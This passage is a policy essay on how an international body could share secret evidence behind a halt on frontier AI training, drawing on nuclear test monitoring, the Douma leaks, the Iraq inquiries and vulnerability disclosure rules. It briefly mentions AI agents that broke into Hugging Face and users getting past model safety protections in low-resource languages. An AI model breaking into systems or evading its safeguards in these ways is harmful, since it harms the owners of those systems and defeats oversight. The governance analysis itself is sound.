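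Raw data is the easiest of these to supply. The technical body could publish a table of its trial with one row for each of the 120 volunteers, showing which group they were in, how long they worked and whether they succeeded. The table would not help anyone make a pathogen, but a statistician in State C could use it to recalculate the 30-point difference and look for signs that the two groups were not comparable.

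More data would not make up for a lack of skill. State C may have good virologists and statisticians but nobody who has tried to get the best performance out of a frontier model. Without such a person, it might not notice that the evaluators had set M up badly.

A skilled tester still needs access to the model. The American directive of June 2026 cut off every foreign national from two of the best models. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an article in the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy argues that such controls leave other countries very unsure who will get access to frontier models. If the developer had published M's weights, State C could download and test M, and nobody could take it away. But anyone else could also download M and remove its safeguards.

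### The nuclear test ban's shared sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides the best example of evidence that weak and powerful states share. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. They record tremors, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases.

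The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where computers and then analysts check it for possible explosions. More than 30 gigabytes a day pass from the stations to the centre and from the centre to member states, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. A state can take all the raw data, a bulletin of events or its own selection, as described in the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. The centre offers its analysis, but member states make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

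The CTBTO also helps states that could not otherwise use the data. It trains analysts for national data centres, including one from the Solomon Islands. Since 2022 it has also run a programme supplying equipment to the least developed countries (the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*).

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. Other countries could check the network's records instead of taking his word or Washington's. But the network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so the records could not rule out a smaller test.

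*Putting the CTBT into practice* explains that once the treaty is in force, a state with serious concerns will be able to ask for an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve it, and no country would have a veto.

### Which AI evidence could every state receive?

Some evidence about AI could go to every member of a halt agreement in the same way.

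| Evidence | How members could get it | What it would leave unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Manufacturers and customs offices report to a shared register | Smuggled chips, and what buyers do with the rest |
| Power use | Meters at large data centres send readings to every member | What the chips are calculating |
| Incident reports | Developers use a standard form and leave out hazardous details | Incidents that developers miss or hide |
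| Results of joint tests | Testers from several countries run the same test and publish the scores | Whether a high score means real danger |

Customs records could reveal a surge in a country's chip imports. Wasil and colleagues note that a cheating state could make its own chips or rely on older ones, and could hide a data centre's electricity use by building the centre inside a power station. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that would detect tampering and report it remotely.

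Incident reports may be the best place to start because, as the UN's scientific panel points out in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. State C, for example, might have had one odd case in a hospital that made sense only when compared with four others abroad.

State B's report on the managers' messages could not go to everyone, and neither could M's weights, the prompts or the volunteers' transcripts. If the technical body sent the transcripts to a hundred national centres, the transcripts would be only as secure as the most careless centre kept them.

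The comparison with nuclear tests has a more basic limit. The explosion that the treaty bans causes tremors that other states can detect from their own territory without permission. No sensor outside a data centre can detect that M gives good laboratory advice, so State C would need to take part in the testing itself.

The body could, for instance, divide its trial among laboratories in four countries, two of them without frontier developers. M would stay on the developer's machines, and the volunteers would use it remotely. Each laboratory would have only 15 people in each group, too few to prove much alone. But State C could watch its own laboratory's work directly and see whether the other laboratories' results were very different from its own.

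### How the North Korea panel ended

The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea had eight members, including experts from the United States, Russia and China, and the Security Council published most of the panel's reports. A country with no satellites could read about North Korean smuggling in a document that experts from rival powers had worked on together.

By early 2024, the panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. On 28 March, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members of the Council voted for renewal and China abstained. In April, three of the experts went to Ukraine, examined the debris of a missile that had hit Kharkiv and concluded that the missile was North Korean. The mandate expired at the end of the month, but the sanctions stayed in force.

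In October 2024, eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team may be just as accurate as the panel was, but its members are governments, all of them allies or close partners of the United States. A country that trusted the old panel because it included Russian and Chinese experts has less reason to trust the new team.

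After the veto, the United States and Russia still had their own satellites and spies, but many smaller countries lost their main source of information. A halt agreement should therefore give every member a continuously updated copy of the shared data, as the CTBTO does for states that ask for it. If a great power later closed the technical body, State C would still have the records and the people it had trained to read them.

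### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN chose them from more than 2,600 applicants and releases the panel's assessments to all member states at the same time. A state without a strong intelligence service would not have to wait for a great power to pass them on.

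But the panel could tell State C little about the secret part of M's file. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to assessing existing research outside the military domain, and gives it no right to demand a model, question a developer or read closed evidence. The panel could assess research on a beginner's use of a model to try to make a pathogen, but not on an army's use of the same model.

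The panel has already worked within these limits. In September 2026 it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, drawing on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief could be detailed because OpenAI had released so much. If a developer kept a similar incident secret, the panel would have almost nothing to assess.

The UN AI panel's conclusions are open to dispute even when the evidence is public. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the models. They also call the panel opaque.

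Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries when the UN was setting up the panel, raises other concerns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works, but richer countries strongly opposed this. State C might want governments to have that say, but it would also give States A and B more influence.

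The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027. It could let a few members read closed evidence and tell every state whether a public summary of it was fair.

### The testing network and regional pooling

Governments also have an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

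In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers tested Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, on existing sets of questions. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how they recorded choices such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers to see how differences in method affected the results. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports on a later exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems.

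This is useful practice for State C's testers, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers much less help with a case like M's. Its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to measure whether a model helps people do something, which are the two questions State C must answer. The network is also voluntary and cannot compel a developer to provide a model. Britain's institute may test a model under its own agreement with a developer, but that doesn't entitle Kenya to the results.

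Countries that cannot afford their own testers could share them. The national centres that analyse nuclear test data for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed in 2019 to pool their expertise, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. State C and its neighbours could jointly employ a dozen people, including a biologist, a statistician and several experienced model testers. The agreement would still have to give these testers a right of access to the models. Stronger international checks have some political support. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

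A regional team might find things that the great powers missed. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the UN panel's work published in November 2026, notes that users can get past safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. If M refused to discuss a pathogen in English but explained it in State C's main language, State C's testers would be well placed to discover the gap.

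### Would a halt freeze the existing lead?

State C may also suspect that the leaders want a halt because they are ahead. A halt would let them keep the models they had already trained, while other states remained their customers. India has long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India never signed, and Indian officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

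Supporters of a halt reply that State C bears the risk too. A pathogen made with M's help could reach State C even if it has no data centres. The UN panel warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders. It also considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI, because they have less capacity to limit the damage. These risks give State C a strong reason to care whether M is dangerous, but they aren't evidence that it is. A great power could also use them to hurry State C into a vote.

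A country has the most reason to fear a frozen lead when its developers are close behind the leaders. State C is far behind and may be falling further back, so a halt could stop the gap from growing. State C could also keep using smaller, task-specific models, which have already brought benefits in health and farming. But the leaders would still have M and could keep profiting from it if the agreement let them use existing models.

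The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to make up for a similar inequality. It promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power, and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. More than fifty years later, those powers still have thousands of warheads. If State C is offered access to models and computing power in return for a halt, it should therefore insist that the access begin on the same day as the halt.

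## How does undisclosed evidence affect acceptance of a halt and compliance with it?

Suppose the council adopts the finding on M, with State C voting in favour. A dozen governments must order their companies to stop frontier training, although most of the people who will lose by the halt have read only the two-page summary. Some of these people will obey because the agreement requires it, but others will want to know whether the finding is true.

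### Lawful, legitimate and obeyed

A halt is lawful if the body that orders it has followed the agreement's rules. Here, it is legitimate if people believe the decision deserves their obedience. Compliance means obeying the order. A company can comply with an order it considers illegitimate, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026, and a government can ignore a lawful order that its voters dislike.

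International bodies can rarely force states to comply, so political scientists expect their legitimacy to matter a great deal. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* argues that an organisation may secure compliance more easily if citizens think it uses its authority appropriately. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance*, point out that scholars had linked legitimacy to compliance within countries but had not systematically tested the link for international organisations.

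Several groups have to be convinced that a halt is justified. Governments decide whether to enforce it. Developers decide whether to obey, sue or move their work abroad. Their staff matter because a company can't easily carry out a large training run in secret without their help. An engineer who believes that M is dangerous may report such a run, while one who thinks the halt is a political trick may help to hide it. The public can vote out a government for enforcing the halt or for failing to enforce it.

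These audiences would see different evidence. M's developer could send vetted staff to read the volunteers' transcripts, but a competitor in another country, which also has to stop training, would get only the summary. The competitor could therefore be harder to convince than M's developer.

### How secrecy could weaken a halt

Secrecy most directly weakens belief in the conclusion. Someone who reads only that specialists consider M dangerous can't tell whether it was tested carefully, and will reasonably give the conclusion less weight than someone who has checked the work.

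People who can't assess the evidence will instead judge the motives of whoever holds it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Even if the NSA's tests are excellent, a foreign minister may know only that a spy agency ran them.

Secrecy also makes it hard to show that a mistake has been corrected or a danger removed. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, outsiders could not tell what had changed. If M's developer removed the dangerous ability and the technical body ended the halt, people who had never seen evidence of the ability could not confirm that it was gone. They might conclude that the danger was invented, or that the company had paid to have the halt lifted.

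A government that never intended to comply with a halt can say that it doubts the secret evidence, and outsiders cannot tell this excuse from honest doubt. Publishing the evidence would not change that government's mind, but it would remove the excuse and help other governments justify sanctions to their voters.

### A threshold for compliance

A simple model shows when lower belief would change a state's decision. Suppose a state compares the cost of a halt with the harm it expects the halt to prevent. It complies if

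belief that the danger is real > cost of the halt ÷ harm avoided if the danger is real

If a state would lose 10 units by stopping training and suffer 30 units of harm if the danger is real, it would stop once it put the probability of danger above 33%. The engineer's memo raised belief in the danger to 47%, but State B's accusation alone raised it to only 25%. A state that could read the memo would therefore stop training, while a state that had only State B's word would continue.

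Secrecy changes only some states' decisions. A state that has heard only the accusation believes it at 25% and expects the halt to prevent 7.5 units of harm. After reading the memo, it believes the accusation at 47% and expects the halt to prevent about 14. A state without a frontier developer might lose only 2 units by halting, so it would comply without seeing the memo. A state that expected to lose 20 would refuse even after reading it. The missing evidence matters for states that would lose between 7.5 and 14, perhaps because they have one promising developer and little else at stake.

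The model's biggest omission is free riding. In the model, a state's own halt prevents the whole harm, but if a dozen countries train frontier AI, one country's halt may prevent very little. Suppose it prevents 3 of the 30. The state would still lose 10 by halting, so it would refuse even if it were certain of the danger. It would do best if every other country stopped and it kept training.

Penalties can change this. If the state would lose 9 in sanctions and reputation by defecting, it loses only 1 more by halting, and the threshold is 33% again. But secrecy may reduce the penalties too, because other governments are less willing to punish a state for doubting evidence that they haven't seen either. If the penalty falls from 9 to 8, the threshold doubles to 67%, and a state that is 47% confident in the finding no longer has enough reason to halt. A small drop in penalties can therefore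 end a halt that depends on them.

The model also treats a state as a single rational actor, when ministers may care more about an election or a friendly company than about the national interest. And it leaves out the effect of future findings on present compliance. A government might obey a finding it doubts because it wants its rivals to obey the next one.

States can accept intrusive measures when they are convinced of a danger. Finke argues that governments agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections because many of them thought the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at at least one in three. But those governments had all seen what happened to Hiroshima, and a successful halt would prevent any comparable disaster for states to see.

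### Experiments on secrecy and fairness

Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, measured how secrecy affects public opinion. In July 2017 they asked 2,575 people, from a panel representative of the German population, to rate an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one. Each half was divided into three groups, which all read about the same agreement. The first group was told nothing about the negotiations, the second that every proposal went online immediately, and the third that the talks were secret and only the results were published afterwards.

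| Estimated chance of a positive rating | No information | Open talks | Secret talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade agreement | 44% | 56% | 36% |
| Environmental agreement | 76% | 76% | 57% |

Across the whole sample, secrecy cut the chance of a positive rating by an average of about 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 20). Openness helped the trade agreement but had no detectable effect on the environmental one, which most people already liked. A halt might resemble the environmental agreement in countries where people already favour limits on AI. If so, secrecy could lose it many supporters, while openness would add few. Finke thinks it plausible that people in the United States and Britain favour such limits, though there is little data from most other countries.

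However, the experiment tested secret talks, not secret evidence. The respondents learned that they could eventually read the results, whereas the public could not read M's transcripts. On the other hand, nobody gave the respondents a reason for the secrecy, and people may be more forgiving when the secret is how to make a pathogen.

An experiment on reason-giving suggests that a request for a halt would need a real reason. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues reported asking 120 people at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason that the person had to make copies. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none (24% agreed in both cases), while being in a rush persuaded 42%. Letting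 someone use a photocopier first is very different from agreeing to a treaty, but a halt is a very large request, and "for reasons of national security" may be close to an empty reason.

Tokhi and colleagues ran a survey experiment with more than 900 officials of 35 international organisations on what makes member states comply. The officials expected more compliance if every state could take part in decisions and if the organisation could impose material sanctions. They thought such sanctions worked better than damage to a state's reputation. They did not expect more compliance from better monitoring by itself, or from bringing in outside experts to produce knowledge.

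This suggests that giving State C a real say might do more to win compliance than sending it another table of results. Research in social psychology that the three authors cite plausibly explains why. It finds that people who are unsure whether a decision is right judge it by the fairness of the procedure, and closed evidence leaves almost everyone unsure. But the officials were predicting what states would do, and some may have been defending the way their own organisations work. Neither experiment observed a government deciding whether to comply.

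Who defends the finding may matter as well. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* compared the effects of praise and criticism of five organisations, including the UN and the World Trade Organization. Criticism changed opinion more than praise did, and national governments and civil society groups had more influence than the organisations themselves. The effects were less consistent for the UN and the EU. A statement by State C's government that its specialists had read the file and agreed with the finding would therefore probably persuade more people than a press conference by the technical body.

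It could also test its wording in advance. Researchers could randomly assign people in several countries to read a bare announcement that M is dangerous, a summary with the trial's numbers, or the same summary with an endorsement from a local specialist who had seen the transcripts. About 400 people per group in each country would usually be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in support.

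More openness does not always improve a decision. Juhl and Hilpert describe a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee voiced less dissent after their discussions were made more transparent. Juhl and Hilpert also note that later work complicates this result. The specialists who read M's transcripts might likewise withhold their doubts if the public could read everything they said.

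### The Douma leaks

Doubts that an organisation keeps to itself can do more damage if they later become public. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at its alleged chemical weapons sites a week later. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, sent a team to find out whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In March 2019 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used one, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas.

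The OPCW did not name its witnesses or outside experts, to protect them from harm and interference. According to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), the organization assumed that people would trust qualified scientists without being told how they had reached their conclusions. The website has long argued against claims that rebels faked the chemical attack in Syria, but it concedes that this secrecy left the inspectors open to criticism.

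In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which was sceptical of the official account, published a leaked assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. He had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene of the alleged chemical attack in Douma. SABC News reported that he saw a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. The team's final report had not mentioned his view. Henderson wrote only of probabilities, but the group announced that the staging was now beyond reasonable doubt. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* also demanded an independent re-examination of all the OPCW's earlier investigations of alleged chemical attacks in Syria.

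The OPCW had a fairly good answer, but gave it after the leak, when it looked like an excuse. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson was not a member of the team and had not seen all its witness interviews and laboratory results, or the work of three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) reported that three engineering studies commissioned by the team contradicted him.

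Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had drafted much of an interim report, complained that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths (Whelan, 2026). When he raised this with the OPCW's director-general, he was reminded of his secrecy agreement. An internal email, which the OPCW later submitted to a tribunal, told staff that the director-general's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The OPCW replied that Whelan had agreed to the interim report in writing and had left before the team did most of its analysis.

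The OPCW found that both men had deliberately breached confidentiality, though it lacked evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website. Whelan challenged his sanction at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000. The judges did not consider what had happened in Douma, but people who believed the attack was staged called the ruling a vindication.

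Later evidence has mostly supported the finding. In 2023 a second OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. After the Syrian government fell, two doctors and a nurse said it had forced them to give investigators false testimony, as Abou Rahal (2024) reported in *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*. The leaked documents also disproved a claim that the OPCW had doctored a draft report, according to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019).

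The OPCW was probably right about the attack, but it handled the dissent badly. In March 2019 it could have written that one inspector thought somebody had placed the cylinders by hand, and explained why three outside experts disagreed. It could have treated the toxicologists' opinion the same way, which would have left much less to leak. The technical body should let any member of staff file an objection to the finding on M. It should then answer the objection in writing and publish both, without the hazardous details.

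This would not satisfy a government that has decided to reject the finding. Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack* reports that Syria and Russia called the second OPCW team illegal and refused to cooperate with it. A true detail from a confidential file can also mislead. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a secret laboratory report on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that Russian state media said their country had never produced. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample, which it used to check that its laboratories worked properly.

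Douma is better evidence about whether people believe findings than about whether governments comply. The missile strikes took place before the OPCW reported anything, and it is hard to identify a government that changed its behaviour because of the leaks.

### When publicity weakens a rule

Openness can also reduce compliance if it reveals that other states are cheating. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), give two reasons. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns that many others break a rule will expect less disgrace for breaking it too. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns that an enemy is building a weapon may want one of its own for protection.

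Disclosing evidence of a violation could undo a halt. Suppose the technical body discovers that State D is secretly training a frontier model. If the body tells everyone, other states may decide that defecting is common and carries little penalty. They may also decide that their own restraint prevents less harm than they had thought, because a dangerous model will be built anyway. In the threshold model, either change makes a state less likely to comply, however strongly it believes in the danger.

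Carnegie and Carson use a formal model to work out when an enforcer should hide a violation. The model has a violator, a third state that might copy it, and an enforcer who knows more than the third state. The enforcer should hide the violation only if exposure would not make the violator stop and the third state would probably break the rule too. Otherwise, it should publish.

They tested this against declassified American documents about other countries' nuclear programmes. American leaders tended to hide what they knew when they thought a programme was irreversible and neighbours might respond with their own. Otherwise they shared it. The documents are good evidence of what those leaders feared, but they can't establish that publicity would have caused it.

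Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that hiding violations also has a drawback. Once states know that an enforcer sometimes conceals cheating, they suspect cheating even when there is none. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, might reduce this problem.

The technical body should probably have no power to hide State D's training run. A single run might produce a model as dangerous as M, and other governments could neither put pressure on State D nor prepare for the model if they did not know about the run. The secret might also leak, which would make the body look like State D's accomplice. The body can weaken the pessimism mechanism by reporting compliance alongside violations. A report that inspectors had confirmed a halt in eleven countries and found a violation in the twelfth would make State D look like an exception.

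### Would an announcement speed up rivals?

Carnegie and Carson wrote about broken rules, but announcing what M can do might provoke a similar response before anyone has broken one. A rival government would learn that the ability exists and that somebody else has it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Soviet spies had told Stalin about the American bomb project long before August 1945, but he set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet one within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima.

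Silence can reveal much the same information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An order to stop frontier training in a dozen countries would be far more conspicuous than missing papers. It would reveal that some model had crossed a threshold, so secrecy could hide only which ability the model had and how its developer had produced it.

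How much of a finding the body should withhold depends on the capability. Few governments would race to build a model because it helps beginners make pathogens, since a state that wants biological weapons can employ specialists. But almost every intelligence service would want a model that can break into well-defended networks. When the body finds that a model can do this, it should guard the training method and the types of system the model defeated more closely than the fact that the model crossed the threshold.

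A halt also gives some protection that was missing in 1945, because it forbids the training a rival would need to catch up. This protection depends on how well inspections work. If a government thinks it could train a model without being caught, a vivid account of what M can do may persuade it to try.

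## When should the evidence be made public?

The reasons for keeping parts of M's file secret will expire at different times. The engineer may reach safety next month, and a rival may work out the developer's training technique within a year, but the laboratory advice in the transcripts could stay dangerous for decades. The technical body therefore needs a rule for releasing each part.

### What later disclosure can and cannot do

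Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that a few cleared readers missed. In September 2002 MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, circulated two reports from a new source on Iraqi chemical weapons. It thought the first was too sensitive to show to the defence ministry's chemical weapons experts. The second described nerve agent in glass containers. Within weeks somebody pointed out that chemical munitions rarely use glass and that the thriller *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in glass beads. MI6 withdrew both reports in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

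A supplier is also less likely to exaggerate if it expects outsiders to check its claims while the people who made them are still in office. A promise to publish in 25 years would deter few ministers from exaggerating.

Outsiders can also use old files to judge the body's record. Suppose it has made ten findings and was 90% sure of each. Years later, new specialists could test the sealed models again and count how many findings were right. Ten findings is a small sample, though, and a body that is right only 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. The body should also release the cases in which it decided against a halt, because a danger it missed would be among those.

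Disclosing the evidence later can't undo the damage from a wrong decision. If the body stopped training for a year by mistake, a correction would not give developers the year back or help patients who needed a drug that a new model might have found. If the body wrongly cleared M and somebody used it to make a pathogen that killed people, disclosure would come too late to prevent those deaths.

### The Iraq inquiries

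After the invasion of Iraq, three inquiries read the secret intelligence on the country's weapons. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led the American inquiry, the WMD Commission. In Britain, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a short review. Sir John Chilcot, another former official, led a much longer inquiry into the whole war.

| Inquiry | Time taken | Access | Finding on how officials presented the evidence | What changed |
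| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silberman-Robb, 2005 | Almost 14 months | Thousands of documents and hundreds of interviews | Analysts did not make clear how much they were assuming | President Bush accepted most of the 74 recommendations, and the FBI put its security and intelligence work into one branch |
| Butler, 2004 | Five months | Secret intelligence reports and assessments, read in private | The government's public dossier left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was | MI6 tightened its checks on sources, and the government appointed a head of intelligence analysis |
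| Chilcot, 2016 | Seven years | More than 150,000 government documents and about 150 witnesses | Ministers described the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify | The defence ministry wrote a handbook that encourages officials to challenge plans |

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that they had distorted the evidence, but it criticised the president's daily intelligence briefings for overstating the case with attention-grabbing headlines and repeated use of questionable data. A reader who saw the same weak claim on several mornings could easily have mistaken it for several pieces of evidence.

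The Commission did not examine what politicians did with the intelligence. Silberman said it had no authority to do so, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*. A Senate committee examined that question and finished in June 2008, more than five years after the invasion.

Chilcot could examine ministers as well as the intelligence agencies, but he had no automatic right to publish the documents he saw. He argued with the government for years over notes that the prime minister, Tony Blair, had sent to Bush. One of them, from July 2002, begins with a promise to be with Bush "whatever". The public could not read it until nine years after Blair left office. Anyone who reviews the finding on M should therefore have the right to publish the evidence as well as read it, subject only to the release rules in the agreement. The first review should also be short, like Butler's, so that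 the body can correct a mistake while the halt is still in force.

### Release by date, event or panel

The American system for classified documents combines several release rules, which *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out in full. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises the system.

An official who classifies a document must choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If no earlier date suits, the usual period is 10 years, and the official can extend it to 25. Records of lasting historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency can claim an exemption for some of these records, such as those that would expose an intelligence method or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Most exemptions end after 50 years. Those that protect a human source or the key design of such a weapon can last 75 years,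 or longer if an appeals panel agrees.

A fixed release date is easy to enforce, but somebody has to guess years ahead how long the danger will last. Tying release to an event can match the danger more closely, if people can tell when the event has happened. For exemptions at 25 years and beyond, an agency that chooses an event must name one that is specific and "independently verifiable". "The developer has deleted every copy of M" might just pass that test, because inspectors could look for copies. Choosing "M is no longer dangerous" would reopen the original dispute about whether M is dangerous.

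The order also forbids officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, mistakes or embarrassment. Enforcing that rule falls largely to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which hears appeals from people who were refused a document. Only the president can overrule it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 2009 order removed the veto that intelligence agencies had over the panel's decisions.

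The panel often disagrees with the agencies. By 2015 it had reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more of the text in over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). People probably appeal the refusals that look weakest, so the agencies' other decisions may be better. But a supplier's first objection shouldn't be final.

The panel's weakness is that it is slow. It decided 24 appeals in 2019 and had 1,286 waiting, more than 50 years of work at that pace (ISCAP, 2019). More than 1,200 were still waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). That month the panel released 38 documents, dated 1950 to 1975, in an appeal whose number, 2008-026, suggests that it had waited 18 years (ISOO, *Interagency Security Classification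 Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*).

An agency that wants to keep a secret benefits from delay, because the document stays classified during the appeal. Under the order, delay hurts the agency in one situation: when the National Declassification Center asks whether it objects to releasing old records, it normally has a year to answer or it loses the right to object. The technical body could use the same rule with a much shorter deadline, publishing after 30 days unless a panel had upheld an objection.

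Politicians can also order an early review. Congress did this by law for records on the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains. The council could vote to do the same for M.

### The deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers work with far shorter periods. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details, which gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to hurry.

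From 2021, Google's Project Zero research team gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would now publish a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero will handle a flaw differently if attackers are already using it, and may publish sooner if the details are already public or the maker asks. It has also made rare exceptions for hardware.

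The team is making this change because of AI. Attackers can now find the same flaw sooner and use the patch to work out almost at once how to exploit it, so secrecy protects users for less time. The team is also finding several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with makers about whether each one counts as fixed. It is shortening the period gradually because makers warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline.

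Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. It too reported that different people were finding the same flaws more often. Anthropic has more exceptions than Google. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maker that is close to a fix can get another 14 days, and the target for a flaw that attackers are using is seven days. Anthropic can also adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances".

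Such exceptions can weaken a deadline. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public list of flaws, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found ten that were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished, with 168 more due to reach it within a month (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software makers another 30 days. The leniency was understandable, since makers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). But a publisher that can excuse its own delays will probably do so often, so someone outside the technical body should rule on extensions.

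Both organisations reveal a flaw in stages. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began, within about a week of reporting a flaw, to publish the affected product's name and the date when the details were due. Anthropic first lists only a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, then its severity, and finally the project and the type of flaw. The Commerce Department could have done something similar on 12 June 2026 by naming a date for explaining its restrictions on Anthropic's models.

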